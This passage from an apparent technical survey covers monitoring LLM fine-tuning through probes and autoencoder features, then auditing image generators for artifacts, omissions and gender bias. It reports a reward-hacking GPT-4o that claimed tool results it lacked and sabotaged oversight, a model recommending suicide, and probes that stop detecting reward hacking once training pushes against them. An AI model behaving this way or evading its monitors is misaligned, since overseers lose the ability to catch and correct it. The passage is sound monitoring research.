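Most of the turning happened early in pretraining, so the problem should be smaller in a short fine-tuning run. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested the vectors after each later stage of OLMo-3's training. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective mainly after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced the effect only slightly further.

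A repeat of the study on Apertus-8B, which has different training data, found largely the same pattern, except that "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished chat model. A vector can therefore go out of date, and how soon this happens may depend on the trait and the model.

The risk is greater when developers train a model against the probe that monitors it, for example by lowering the reward whenever the probe detects cheating. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied such training at the interpretability company Goodfire. In its reinforcement learning experiments, reward hacking declined, but the original probe got much worse at detecting it if training could directly change the activations the probe read. A new linear probe fitted to the changed model could detect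 the concept again in most settings, but in some experiments the information remained only in a form that a linear probe can't read.

During fine-tuning, the developer should periodically extract the direction again, record its cosine similarity with the original, and test both directions on labelled examples. If the old direction fails and the new one works, the model now represents the concept along a different direction. If both fail, the model may have lost the concept or may represent it in a more complicated way.

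A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model needs a similar check during fine-tuning. A rise in its reconstruction error would be a sign that its features no longer describe the activations well. Wang and colleagues could use the base model's autoencoder because their fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that longer training may need a crosscoder, a variant that learns features for two models together.

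### What to log and when to stop

Barez and colleagues propose a loop of four steps: monitor a quantity at checkpoints, set its acceptable range in advance, intervene if the quantity leaves that range, and evaluate the model again. They know of no published system that runs the whole loop at scale. The schedule below is a reasonable starting point based on the experiments above, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

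| What to log | How often | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of the training data onto each trait direction | Before the run and whenever the data changes | The starting model's own answers |
| Value of each chosen unit on a fixed set of neutral texts | Every 5 to 10 steps at first, then less often | The starting model, a harmless control run and random directions |
| Behavioural tests, including one for the trained task | At regular checkpoints and after every alarm | The starting model and the control run |
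| Accuracy of the old and refitted directions, or the autoencoder's reconstruction error | At the same checkpoints | The starting model |

The first steps need close attention because fine-tuning can change a model quickly. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o became partly incoherent after 5 to 10 steps. Measuring a unit on fixed texts takes little compute, since the model doesn't have to write anything. It also ensures that any change in the measurement comes from the weights and not from different wording in the replies.

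The control run should use harmless data of the same kind and length, with the same training settings. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes tracking internal measures against matched benign runs. Measuring change along random directions shows how far the activations have moved in general. High similarity between successive checkpoints is not very informative without such a comparison, because they are similar in most respects anyway.

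The developer should set written limits before the run starts. Madsen and colleagues, for example, kept training Steerling despite its warning signs. Written limits make it harder to explain away a bad curve halfway through an expensive run.

When a unit crosses its limit, the developer should pause the run rather than discard it, then carry out wider behavioural tests and inspect the recent training data. If the tests reveal a fault, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint and start two continuations that differ in one respect, such as whether they include a suspicious batch of data. If the unit rises in only one continuation, that difference probably caused the rise.

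When 5% of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues' models still passed the misalignment test, so the alarm was better evidence of a problem in the data than in the model. If the tests find nothing, it would make sense to clean the data and continue training with more frequent tests when the trait is minor, but it would be safer to return to an earlier checkpoint when the trait is dangerous.

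### False alarms

Wang and colleagues could separate all their misaligned models from the aligned ones using only the toxic persona feature. But they had selected the feature using many of the same misaligned models, so a developer can't infer from this result how often it would falsely flag harmless fine-tuning runs of a different kind.

Some measures change during any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that hallucination increased whether or not the training data was harmful, so for one comparison they subtracted the scores of the model trained on secure code.

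False alarms also increase with the number of units tracked. Suppose a developer tracks 20 traits over 50 checkpoints and flags any value more than three standard deviations above the average of the control runs. If the noise follows a normal distribution, each measurement has about a 0.135% chance of a false alarm, so the 1,000 measurements produce 1.35 false alarms per run on average. Estimating the standard deviation from only a few control runs makes false alarms more frequent. Requiring a second, separate set of texts to confirm the rise would remove many of them.

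The content of the texts can also make the measurement misleading, which is another reason to use neutral texts. The toxic persona feature responds strongly to prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules, a common way to get around its safety training. Wang and colleagues used the feature to distinguish these prompts from harmless ones with a score of 0.96 out of 1. If a developer measured the feature on safety training data full of such prompts, its activation would be high even if the model correctly refused them all.

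An alarm can still be correct when the behavioural score is low. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, in which the answers passed programming tests by cheating. The resulting model scored 0% on the 44 misalignment prompts, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. In further tests, the reward-hacking model was more likely to claim results from tools it did not have and to sabotage human oversight.

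### Faults for which nobody chose a feature

In the reward hacking experiment, a feature chosen for one fault helped to reveal another, but developers can't rely on this. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some of the models gave both incoherent and misaligned replies even though the toxic persona feature stayed nearly inactive. The researchers think this was a different problem from emergent misalignment, since the misalignment almost disappeared when they considered only coherent models.

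Some traits are difficult to monitor because the usual method can't extract a direction for them. If a model refuses to act out a trait, there are no replies to average. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a vector from a related fine-tuned model can sometimes be used instead. The paper does not establish whether its map of traits would still hold after further fine-tuning.

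A sparse autoencoder allows a broader search, because a developer can rank all the features by how much they changed. Wang and colleagues did this ranking with only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, without the 44 prompts that reveal the fault. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so someone reading through the top 100 would have come across all four.

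The reader would still have to pick out the problematic changes from many harmless ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, with a short fine-tuning run, narrow data and an obvious fault. They did not work out how to test which features cause misbehavior when no prompts are known to trigger it.

The researchers found one unexpected fault by reading replies, not from any feature. For internal evaluations, OpenAI used a version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request. Even before the researchers fine-tuned it, this model sometimes recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data made this more frequent.

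## Finding artifacts, missing concepts and overproduced concepts in image generators

This kind of work is easier with images than with text because a program can mark where each object is and compare the result with the generator's activations, position by position. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used this comparison to find channels that produce particular objects and some that produce artifacts. Finding missing objects requires other methods, because an auditor can't look for active channels where the generator has drawn nothing.

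### Matching channels to objects

Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs trained on scenes such as churches, kitchens and living rooms. The layer they examined most closely has 512 channels, each a coarse grid of values. They matched a channel with an object in four steps:

1. Enlarge the channel's grid to the size of the picture.
2. Mark the positions where the value exceeds a threshold.
3. Run a segmentation program, which assigns each pixel of the picture to an object class.
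4. Divide the area that both regions share by the area that at least one of them covers.

The result is the intersection over union (IoU). If a channel is active on 300 pixels, trees cover 400 and the two regions share 200, the IoU is 200 / (300 + 400 − 200) = 0.4. In a dining room generator, one channel matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint.

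The threshold for accepting a label was much lower, at an IoU of 0.05, so the researchers compared their labels with people's. Crowd workers described the 512 channels of a living room generator, and for 201 of them at least half the answers used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these channels a confident label, which matched the workers' word in 104 cases. Most of the other labels were close in meaning, such as "curtain" for "window".

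In a more serious disagreement, people named a channel "sofa" after seeing the pictures that activated it most, but across 1,000 pictures it matched ceilings better. Another channel responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, but the segmentation program has no class for them. It also has no class for "broken", so this method can't label artifact channels.

### Switching channels off and on

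A good match shows that a channel encodes an object. To find out whether the generator relies on it, Bau and colleagues set groups of channels to zero, then to a value typical of the object, and measured

effect = average object area with the channels on − average object area with them off.

Most objects depend on several channels, and testing every possible group would take too long. The researchers therefore gave each channel a setting between 0 and 1 and used an optimiser to search for the settings with the largest effect, with a penalty for using many channels. They then ranked the channels by these settings.

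Ablating 20 channels removed most of the people, curtains and windows from pictures of conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat some objects as a fixed part of a scene, since every conference room has chairs.

Adding objects worked only in some places. Switching on the door channels added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each building, but never to the sky or trees, where later layers cancelled the change. Activating a missing object's channels may therefore fail to restore it, because the rest of the network may suppress it.

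### Twenty artifact channels

To find artifact channels, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures out of a sample of 1,000 that activated each channel most. They flagged channels whose pictures had obvious defects. They found 20 such channels among the 512 in about ten minutes, then set all 20 to zero.

They tested the repair on 10,000 pictures that strongly activated these channels, using FID and 20,000 judgements from crowd workers. The workers judged whether the changed picture looked more realistic than the original, so a score of 50% means the change made no difference. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short summary of the same work, gives different figures and describes the task as picking the more realistic of two images.

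| | FID, 2018 | Preferred to original, 2018 | FID, 2019 | Preferred to original, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 43.16 | – | 52.87 | – |
| 20 artifact channels ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% | 32.11 | 79.0% |
| 20 random channels ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% | 52.27 | 50.8% |

Both versions lead to the same conclusion. Removing the flagged channels clearly improved the pictures, and removing random ones did nothing.

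However, the researchers chose the test pictures because the artifact channels were highly active in them. The improvement therefore applies to some of the generator's worst pictures, and its average output probably improved much less. The choice also weakens the control, because the random channels may be much less active in these pictures.

Still, ablating the channels goes further than the repair by Shen and colleagues, who moved the code of one face at a time, because it changes every picture the generator makes afterwards. It also locates the fault inside the network, although it doesn't explain why training produced such channels.

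The ten-minute visual inspection can be partly automated. For each channel, Bau and colleagues computed the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most. Of the 20 channels with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 flagged by eye.

### Artifacts that survive the ablation

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found defects that this kind of ablation doesn't remove. They labelled pictures from three Progressive GANs by hand and counted artifacts in 17% of the church pictures, 39% of the faces and 41% of the bedrooms. The GAN's discriminator gave overlapping scores to defective and normal pictures, so it was little help in finding the artifacts.

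FID was also unreliable for finding the channels that produce artifacts. In the church generator, the channel with the fifth-worst score out of 512 was most active in pictures that looked natural. A channel can get a bad score simply because the pictures that activate it most differ from the average photograph.

Tousi and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 2,000 labelled pictures to recognise defects. They located each defect with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that influenced a classifier's decision. A channel's defective score is the average intersection over union (IoU) between the defect regions and the regions where the channel is most active.

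Ablating the 20 channels with the highest scores in one layer removed some defects, such as strange shadows, but not a hole in a church wall or a faulty texture. The top 20 did not include all the channels that produced the texture, and ablating 15 texture channels picked by hand removed it. Ablating more of the highest-scoring channels degraded trees and buildings along with the defect.

Their alternative, sequential correction, makes smaller changes in several layers. It takes the 20% of channels with the highest defective scores in each of the early layers and multiplies each activation by

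0.9 × (1 − *s*),

where *s* is the channel's defective score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A channel with a score of 0.8 keeps 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of its activation, and one with a score of 0.3 keeps 63%. Each layer starts from the corrected output of the layer before it.

The table gives the FID of 1,000 defective pictures before and after each correction, with normal pictures from the same generators for comparison.

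| | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective pictures, uncorrected | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random channels ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Channels with worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Channels with highest defective score ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal pictures | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

For faces, choosing channels by FID damaged the pictures more than choosing them at random did. Sequential correction did best on all three datasets, closing 94% of the gap to normal pictures for churches and 64% for bedrooms, but only 23% for faces.

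The raters' judgements differed from the FID results. Raters relabelled 500 corrected pictures from each generator and found 54.5% of the churches, 53.0% of the faces and 46.8% of the bedrooms normal. The results for churches and faces were similar, although by FID the churches were almost repaired and the faces hardly at all. The raters also considered 86% to 96% of the pictures improved. These figures would be easier to interpret if the raters had also relabelled some uncorrected pictures in the same session, since people can label the same picture differently the second time.

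The correction sometimes changed more than the defect. Some faces lost their glasses when only the background was faulty, one face turned to a different angle, and a church changed its structure. Tousi and colleagues suspect that their classifier had learned undesirable features. If it associated glasses with defects, the repair would remove glasses along with artifacts, creating a missing mode. Developers should therefore count objects such as glasses before and after this kind of repair.

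The method needs some changes for newer GANs. In StyleGAN2, a channel doesn't have the same role in every picture, so the researchers computed the scores separately for each one. FID improved only from 117.91 to 113.08 for StyleGAN2 and from 145.15 to 143.85 for U-net GAN. With only 100 pictures per model, differences this small may be noise.

### Objects the generator cannot draw

An auditor can find the objects a generator leaves out by comparing object counts in real and generated pictures, as Bau and colleagues did in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*. Two sets of real photographs also differ somewhat, so they measured that difference as a baseline. Their object-based version of FID was 5.57 between two random samples of 10,000 bedroom photographs, and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Random sampling is therefore unlikely to explain StyleGAN's missing doors and wardrobes.

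A low count could mean that the generator can't draw an object or that it rarely does. To find out which, the researchers took photographs containing the object and looked for the closest picture the generator could make to each one. Searching for a latent code failed even for the generator's own pictures, so they solved an easier problem, which they call layer inversion.

The method splits the generator into a few early layers and the later layers, which turn an activation vector *r* into a picture. It then searches for the *r* whose picture is closest to a given photograph. A trained network provides a first guess, and an optimiser improves it. Every picture the whole generator can make comes from some *r*, so if the later layers can't produce an object from any *r*, the whole generator can't either.

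This argument works only if the search finds a good *r* whenever there is one. On pictures from the generator itself, the search was over 99% accurate. A large difference between a photograph and its reconstruction is therefore probably due to the generator rather than the search.

Large human figures and the parallel bars of a fence disappeared in the reconstructions of church photographs, while the rest of the scene stayed recognisable. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

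The test can reveal objects that the generator cannot produce, but it cannot confirm that the generator can produce the others. If an object appears in the reconstruction, the later layers can draw it, but the early layers may never produce the activations it needs.

Bau and colleagues did not explain why the generator omits some objects or try to restore them. Rarity can't be the whole reason, because the church generator omitted people, who were more common in the photographs than some objects it drew, such as fountains. People vary greatly in pose and clothing, so the difficulty of drawing them may also be a reason.

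### Searching without a list of objects

Counting objects works only for classes the segmentation program can recognize. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) replaced these classes with 32,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. They call a concept a blindspot if a generator produces it much less or more often than it appears in real images.

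The researchers sampled 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. They generated one image from each caption with each of four diffusion models trained on all or part of that collection: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They then ran the real and generated images through the image model DINOv2, and the autoencoder converted its activations into concepts.

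They used an archetypal autoencoder, in which each feature's direction must be a weighted average of real activations. This makes the features depend less on the random seed. They trained it on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection.

Each concept *k* receives the score

*δ*ₖ = *σ*(average activation in generated images − average activation in real images),

where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means equal averages, and the cut-offs are 0.1 for suppressed concepts and 0.9 for exaggerated ones.

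Suppose a concept has an average activation of 0.5 in the generated images and 3.0 in the real ones. The difference is −2.5, and *σ*(−2.5) = 1 / (1 + e^2.5) = 0.076, so the concept is suppressed.

The paper also writes the score as a ratio of probabilities. This version treats activations as energies in the physics sense, where a lower energy means a higher probability. Taken literally, it gives e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + e^(−3.0)) = 0.924 for the same example, which would make the concept exaggerated. The published examples fit the first version, so anyone reimplementing the method should avoid the ratio.

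The fixed cut-offs can also miss a rare concept that a generator never draws. To score below 0.1, a concept's average activation has to be at least 2.2 lower in generated images than in real ones. Activations can't be negative, so a concept that averages only 1.0 in real images can't score below *σ*(−1.0) = 0.27, even if the generator never draws it. Bohacek and colleagues also use a temperature of 0.8 for their plots. If they divide the difference by it, as is usual, a fall of about 1.8 is enough, but this concept would still be missed. An auditor should therefore also look at the ratio of the two averages, especially for rare concepts.

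### What the four models suppress and exaggerate

All four models tended to suppress concepts more than exaggerate them. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar blind spots, with a correlation of 0.82 between their scores. Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores correlated much less with those of PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46).

| Concept | Fault | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white areas on documents | Suppressed | All four |
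| Pan | Suppressed | Kandinsky |
| Bird feeder | Suppressed | Kandinsky |
| Glossy DVD disc | Suppressed | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Dark shadow under an animal | Exaggerated | All four |

Bohacek and colleagues looked for concepts that only one model exaggerates and found no clear example.

A low score can also result from an incomplete caption. If a photograph shows a bird feeder but the caption says only "garden decoration", the model isn't prompted to draw one. The researchers tested two of the blindspots directly by having ChatGPT write 50 prompts for each concept and generating five images per prompt. Kandinsky generally failed to draw bird feeders, though a holder or a string sometimes appeared, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw them. Kandinsky could draw DVD discs, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally failed to.

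Each model succeeded where the other failed, so the prompts can't have caused the failures. The evidence covers only two concepts and consists of sample pictures without success rates, but every suppressed concept should be tested this way before anyone calls the suppression a fault.

Close agreement with the real image can also indicate a problem. Among the pairs with almost no difference, the researchers found repeated layouts, such as the same outlines of clothing, which suggested that the model had memorised images from its training data. An auditor who looks only for large differences would miss these cases.

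The models also combined concepts that did not occur together in the real images. These combinations made up a substantial share of the concept pairs in the generated images, although the total number of pairs was about the same in both sets. A model can therefore generate two concepts at the right rate but still pair them incorrectly.

### Rare concepts and preference training

The concepts with the largest differences were often rare in the real images, especially the suppressed ones. This suggests that the models were trained on too few examples of them. Bohacek and colleagues propose giving images of these concepts more weight in training or adding more of them, but did not test this. To establish the cause, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on different numbers of images of, for example, bird feeders.

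The finding is also somewhat odd given the formula, since a rare concept normally has a low average and can't fall far below it. The rare concepts with large gaps must be very active in the few images that show them, or something else about how the averages are calculated must enlarge their gaps. A useful check would be whether the link holds when the gap is expressed as a ratio.

The researchers also compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version given preference training on pairs of pictures. For each caption, they measured the distance between the concepts in the real image and those in the generated one. With preference training, the distances had a smaller median and varied less.

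This result is encouraging, because a method that makes pictures more popular could easily have made them more alike. But it comes from only one pair of models, and it is an average distance over all concepts, so the model may have improved on many common concepts and still be unable to draw a DVD disc.

### Reading a separate vision model

The features in this audit come from DINOv2, not from the generators, so the audit requires only the generated images. The same method would therefore work on a commercial generator whose weights are secret. Using one set of concepts for all the generators also makes them easy to compare, whereas features from inside each generator would first have to be matched with one another.

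The compute required is also modest. Generating the 10,000 images took about 20 hours of processor time per model on Nvidia H200s, and computing the scores took another 3.

But the audit can't locate the cause of a fault inside the generator or repair it, because ablating a DINOv2 feature has no effect on Stable Diffusion. It also misses whatever DINOv2 or the autoencoder misses, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. Since the autoencoder was trained on photographs, it might also respond differently to the texture of generated images, even when they have the same content as photographs.

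Somebody still has to name the features, which is hard to automate. When the researchers showed ChatGPT a picture of a ring on a wooden surface, with a heat map marking the wood as the active region, it described the ring instead of the wood. More detailed instructions did not help, but blacking out everything except the active region did.

*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli et al., 2026) addresses two of these weaknesses. It also applies an autoencoder to a separate vision model, but it compares the whole distribution of each feature's activations between the two sets of images and ranks the features by how much their distributions differ, so it needs no fixed cut-off. To find concepts the autoencoder has no feature for, it trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart, picks the few images most typical of one set, and has a language model describe what those images have in common.

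The test used sets of real photographs with a planted difference. In only about 5% of the pictures, for example, one set might show dogs on surfboards where the other shows dogs with motorcycles. Each answer's score was its similarity in meaning to the true difference. The autoencoder part alone averaged 0.55, compared with 0.30 for an earlier method that captions the images. This is a good test for rare missing modes, but generated images may be harder because they can differ from photographs in many ways at once.

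### Detecting and reducing omissions inside newer generators

Finding the fault inside the generator makes it possible to intervene. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) did both in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, which studies two newer models, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These models sometimes leave out an object named in the prompt, particularly when the prompt names several.

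Both are transformers that process the words of the prompt and the patches of the picture together, so the activations for the word "book" can carry information about whether a book is forming in the picture. To test this, Baek and colleagues generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book". They used two recognition programs to label which objects appeared and kept only the cases where the programs agreed.

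They then trained probes on FLUX's attention heads, the parts of each layer that pass information between words and patches. In the early layers, the probes did little better than chance. In the middle layers, the best probe predicted with 91.0% accuracy whether the object would be present, and probes on 300 of the model's 1,368 heads exceeded 80%. Early in image generation, the probes classified every object as absent, which is correct because the picture is still noise. The predicted probability rose as the object emerged.

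To steer the model, the researchers used the difference between the mean activations for omitted and present objects. They moved the activations towards "omitted", which may seem backwards. In their explanation, the model responds to signs of a missing object by drawing it, so strengthening those signs strengthens the response. They applied the change only to the most informative heads and only in the early denoising steps, when the content takes shape.

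The table shows scores on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture matches its prompt, with prompts that name two to six objects.

| Objects in prompt | FLUX | FLUX, steered | SD 3.5 | SD 3.5, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
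| Average | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The scores rose for every number of objects, although the researchers had computed the directions from prompts with only two. Steering also scored higher than TACA, a recent method that trains a small addition to the model. TACA averaged 0.53 for FLUX and 0.58 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering helped with neglected attributes too, raising FLUX's score for giving objects the right shape from 0.50 to 0.58 on a separate test.

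These results are good evidence that the models rely on the signal. However, the steered models still failed on most prompts with five or six objects. Steering also doesn't change the weights, so the user has to apply it every time.

Baek and colleagues worked with objects that the models usually draw when a prompt names only two objects. Kandinsky's problem with bird feeders is different because it persisted across 50 prompts written for that one object. If a generator's later layers can't draw an object at all, as the inversion test suggested for fences in the church generator, steering the earlier activations is unlikely to help, and the developer will probably have to retrain the model.

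## Finding spurious links and social biases in generated output

The audit of conceptual blindspots found unusual pairs of concepts as well as missing concepts. To check a suspected link, an auditor counts how often the two concepts occur together in the training data and in the output. The auditor then changes one concept inside the model and measures whether the other changes too.

### Copied and amplified links

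In a hypothetical example, a team trains two image generators on the same 1,000 photographs of doctors and 1,000 of nurses. Each generator then produces 1,000 pictures of each occupation.

| | Training data: women / men | Generator A: women / men | Generator B: women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 300 / 700 | 305 / 695 | 120 / 880 |
| Nurses | 850 / 150 | 845 / 155 | 960 / 40 |

Generator A copies the link between occupation and gender, while generator B amplifies it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, use the formula

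amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|,

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* is the percentage in the training pictures. For generator B, this gives |12 − 50| − |30 − 50| = 18 points for doctors and 11 for nurses. For generator A it gives −0.5 for both, which is well within sampling error.

The formula misses reversals in which gender is the majority. If 70% of the generated doctors were women, the score would be zero. Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations where the majority changes, so an auditor should list those separately.

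If a model copies a link from its training data, that suggests starting with the data, for instance by reweighting it and retraining. If the model makes the link stronger than it is in the data, something else also contributes, and balancing the data may not be enough.

Amplification is easy to mismeasure, however. Seshadri and colleagues compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its training pictures from LAION. They used 62 occupations and four prompts that did not mention gender, with 500 pictures for each combination of occupation and prompt. At first, the model seemed to amplify the gender skew by 12.57 points on average.

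But captions often mention gender, especially when it is unexpected. Of the training pictures of female mechanics, 68% had a caption that gave the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt that says only "mechanic" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and those mostly belong to pictures of men. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures, but only 10% of those whose captions didn't mention gender. The model also drew women as 10% of its engineers, so it did not amplify the gender imbalance in the training pictures whose captions resembled the prompt.

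Leaving out captions that mention gender reduced the average amplification to 8.66 points, and then using only the captions closest in wording to the prompts reduced it to 4.35. The remaining amplification ranged from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from differences between the captions and the prompts. A user who asks for an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten, but these comparisons help developers understand why.

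### Changing one concept and measuring the other

The table doesn't show whether the generator links the two concepts internally or which unit carries the link. The auditor has to intervene on the generator to find out.

In the example, the auditor computes a "doctor" direction from equal numbers of men and women, so that the direction doesn't contain gender. The auditor then takes 500 generated portraits with no visible occupation, half of them showing women, and regenerates each from its original random noise with the direction added.

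| | White coat | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Original portraits | 1% | 50% |
| "Doctor" direction added | 81% | 24% |
| Random directions of the same length | 2% | 49% |

Adding the occupation turned many women into men, but adding random directions did not. This is good evidence that the generator relies on a link between the occupation and gender.

The auditor should also test the other direction by raising "female" in pictures of doctors and counting how many lose their white coats. The two results can differ, as they did for glasses and age in Progressive GAN. The intervention can't distinguish a link copied from the training data from one the model amplified, so the auditor also needs counts from both the training data and the output.

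### Locating and scaling the features behind a bias

When the auditor has no direction to start from, a sparse autoencoder can supply candidates. Shi and colleagues built their method, DiffLens, around one and tested it on Stable Diffusion and P2, a diffusion model that generates faces without a prompt. The autoencoder takes activations from the middle block of the U-Net as input. For P2, it has 4,096 features and keeps the 32 strongest. They use the same autoencoder at every denoising step.

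To find the features behind an attribute, the researchers scored each feature's contribution to a classifier's prediction, as described earlier, across 1,000 generated pictures. They kept the 30 highest-scoring features for gender in P2 and multiplied their strengths by a constant. If a feature has strength 2 and the constant is 1.5, its strength becomes 3, so the method adds one unit of that feature's direction to the activations. The picture keeps whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, because the method adds only this difference instead of replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

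For attributes with more than two classes, the method picks a class at random for each batch of pictures. For age, it picks "old" a third of the time and triples the corresponding features. Otherwise it leaves the features unchanged.

The main measure is the fairness discrepancy, the distance between the desired class shares and the class shares in the output. The desired shares were equal. If 66% of the faces are women and 34% are men, the discrepancy is √(0.16² + 0.16²) = 0.226, which is the score of the original P2. The table compares DiffLens with other methods, and lower scores are better.

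| Method | P2: gender | P2: age | P2: race | Stable Diffusion: gender | Stable Diffusion: age | Stable Diffusion: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.226 | 0.592 | 0.718 | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Most active neurons | 0.190 | 0.544 | 0.700 | – | – | – |
| Latent Editing | 0.003 | 0.606 | 0.317 | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| H-Distribution | 0.048 | 0.511 | 0.494 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
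| Latent Direction | – | – | – | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuning | – | – | – | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| DiffLens | 0.002 | 0.401 | 0.447 | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |

Latent Editing and Latent Direction add learned vectors to the same layer, and H-Distribution guides each batch of pictures towards the target shares. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

DiffLens did best on gender and age in both models. In Stable Diffusion, it reduced the gender split from about 90/10 to about 53/47. It was much weaker on race, where one method beat it in P2 and two did in Stable Diffusion. Shi and colleagues suggest that race is harder to define and evaluate and that the data may be unbalanced. The Stable Diffusion test covered only four occupations: doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist.

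The gender correction did not worsen image quality as measured by FID, which improved from 33.38 to 31.93 in P2 and from 120.06 to 112.83 in Stable Diffusion. The improvement may reflect a more varied set of faces that is closer to the varied reference photographs, rather than sharper pictures. In P2, Latent Editing reached a better FID of 29.85, though some of its sample pictures look unrealistic.

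Shi and colleagues also tested the method's two parts, the scoring and the autoencoder, separately on gender in P2. Scaling the autoencoder's most active features, without the scoring, increased the discrepancy from 0.226 to 0.303. Scaling the highest-scoring neurons, without the autoencoder, lowered it to 0.072 but worsened FID to 41.68. The scoring therefore identified what controls gender, and the autoencoder made it possible to change gender without damaging the face.

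The features they found include short hair, moustaches and a head turned to the side. The side pose affected both gender and age, because it often appears in pictures of older men. An auditor can learn from this list which details the generator uses to depict a man, which the discrepancy doesn't reveal. The list doesn't explain why P2 generates too few men.

### Reading gender in the text encoder

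Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained their autoencoder on activations from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's text encoder, which processes the prompt before the image network runs. The activations came from 257,478 short biographies, each labelled with gender and one of 28 professions.

For each profession, the method computes a direction by subtracting the average features of women's biographies from the average features of men's. When a prompt names that profession, the method subtracts a small multiple of this direction from the activations at the job word. For a new profession, it uses a weighted mixture of the stored directions.

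The researchers generated ten pictures for each of 83 professions with prompts that did not mention gender. Their skew score is the average share of the more common gender, so 100 means every profession was shown with only one gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score fell from 85.18 to 83.49, a difference of about 14 pictures out of 830. With ten pictures per profession, a perfectly balanced generator would score about 62 by chance, so nearly all of the bias remained. In SDXL, a larger version, the skew fell by over 6%, but the Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality, dropped from 13.79 to 10.25.

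The results were better for prompts that named a gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of pictures showing the wrong gender fell from 0.84% to 0.06%, though such errors were already rare. Wu and colleagues' claim that they substantially reduced gender bias doesn't fit their own results for neutral prompts.

The formula may be partly responsible because it always subtracts "men minus women", which pushes every profession towards women. That helps with plumbers but should worsen the skew for nurses. Some of the bias may also arise in the image network, which changes to the prompt's activations affect only indirectly.

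### Newer image generators

Newer models still show this bias. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four versions of Stable Diffusion with the US workforce, using 100 pictures per occupation and model. The pictures underrepresented women by an average of 27.1 percentage points in version 1.5, 27.6 in version 2.1, 31.2 in SDXL and 20.4 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The newest version was the least skewed, but progress was small and uneven. Women make up 48% of scientists in the workforce figures but only 1% to 18% of the generated scientists.

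In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the bias inside two transformer models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. Starting from the same random noise, they ran two prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race. They repeated the first run, copying one layer's image activations from the second run into it during the early denoising steps. The more the result looked like the second image, the more that layer mattered. Four layers stood out in FLUX.1-dev, and they selected six in Stable Diffusion 3.

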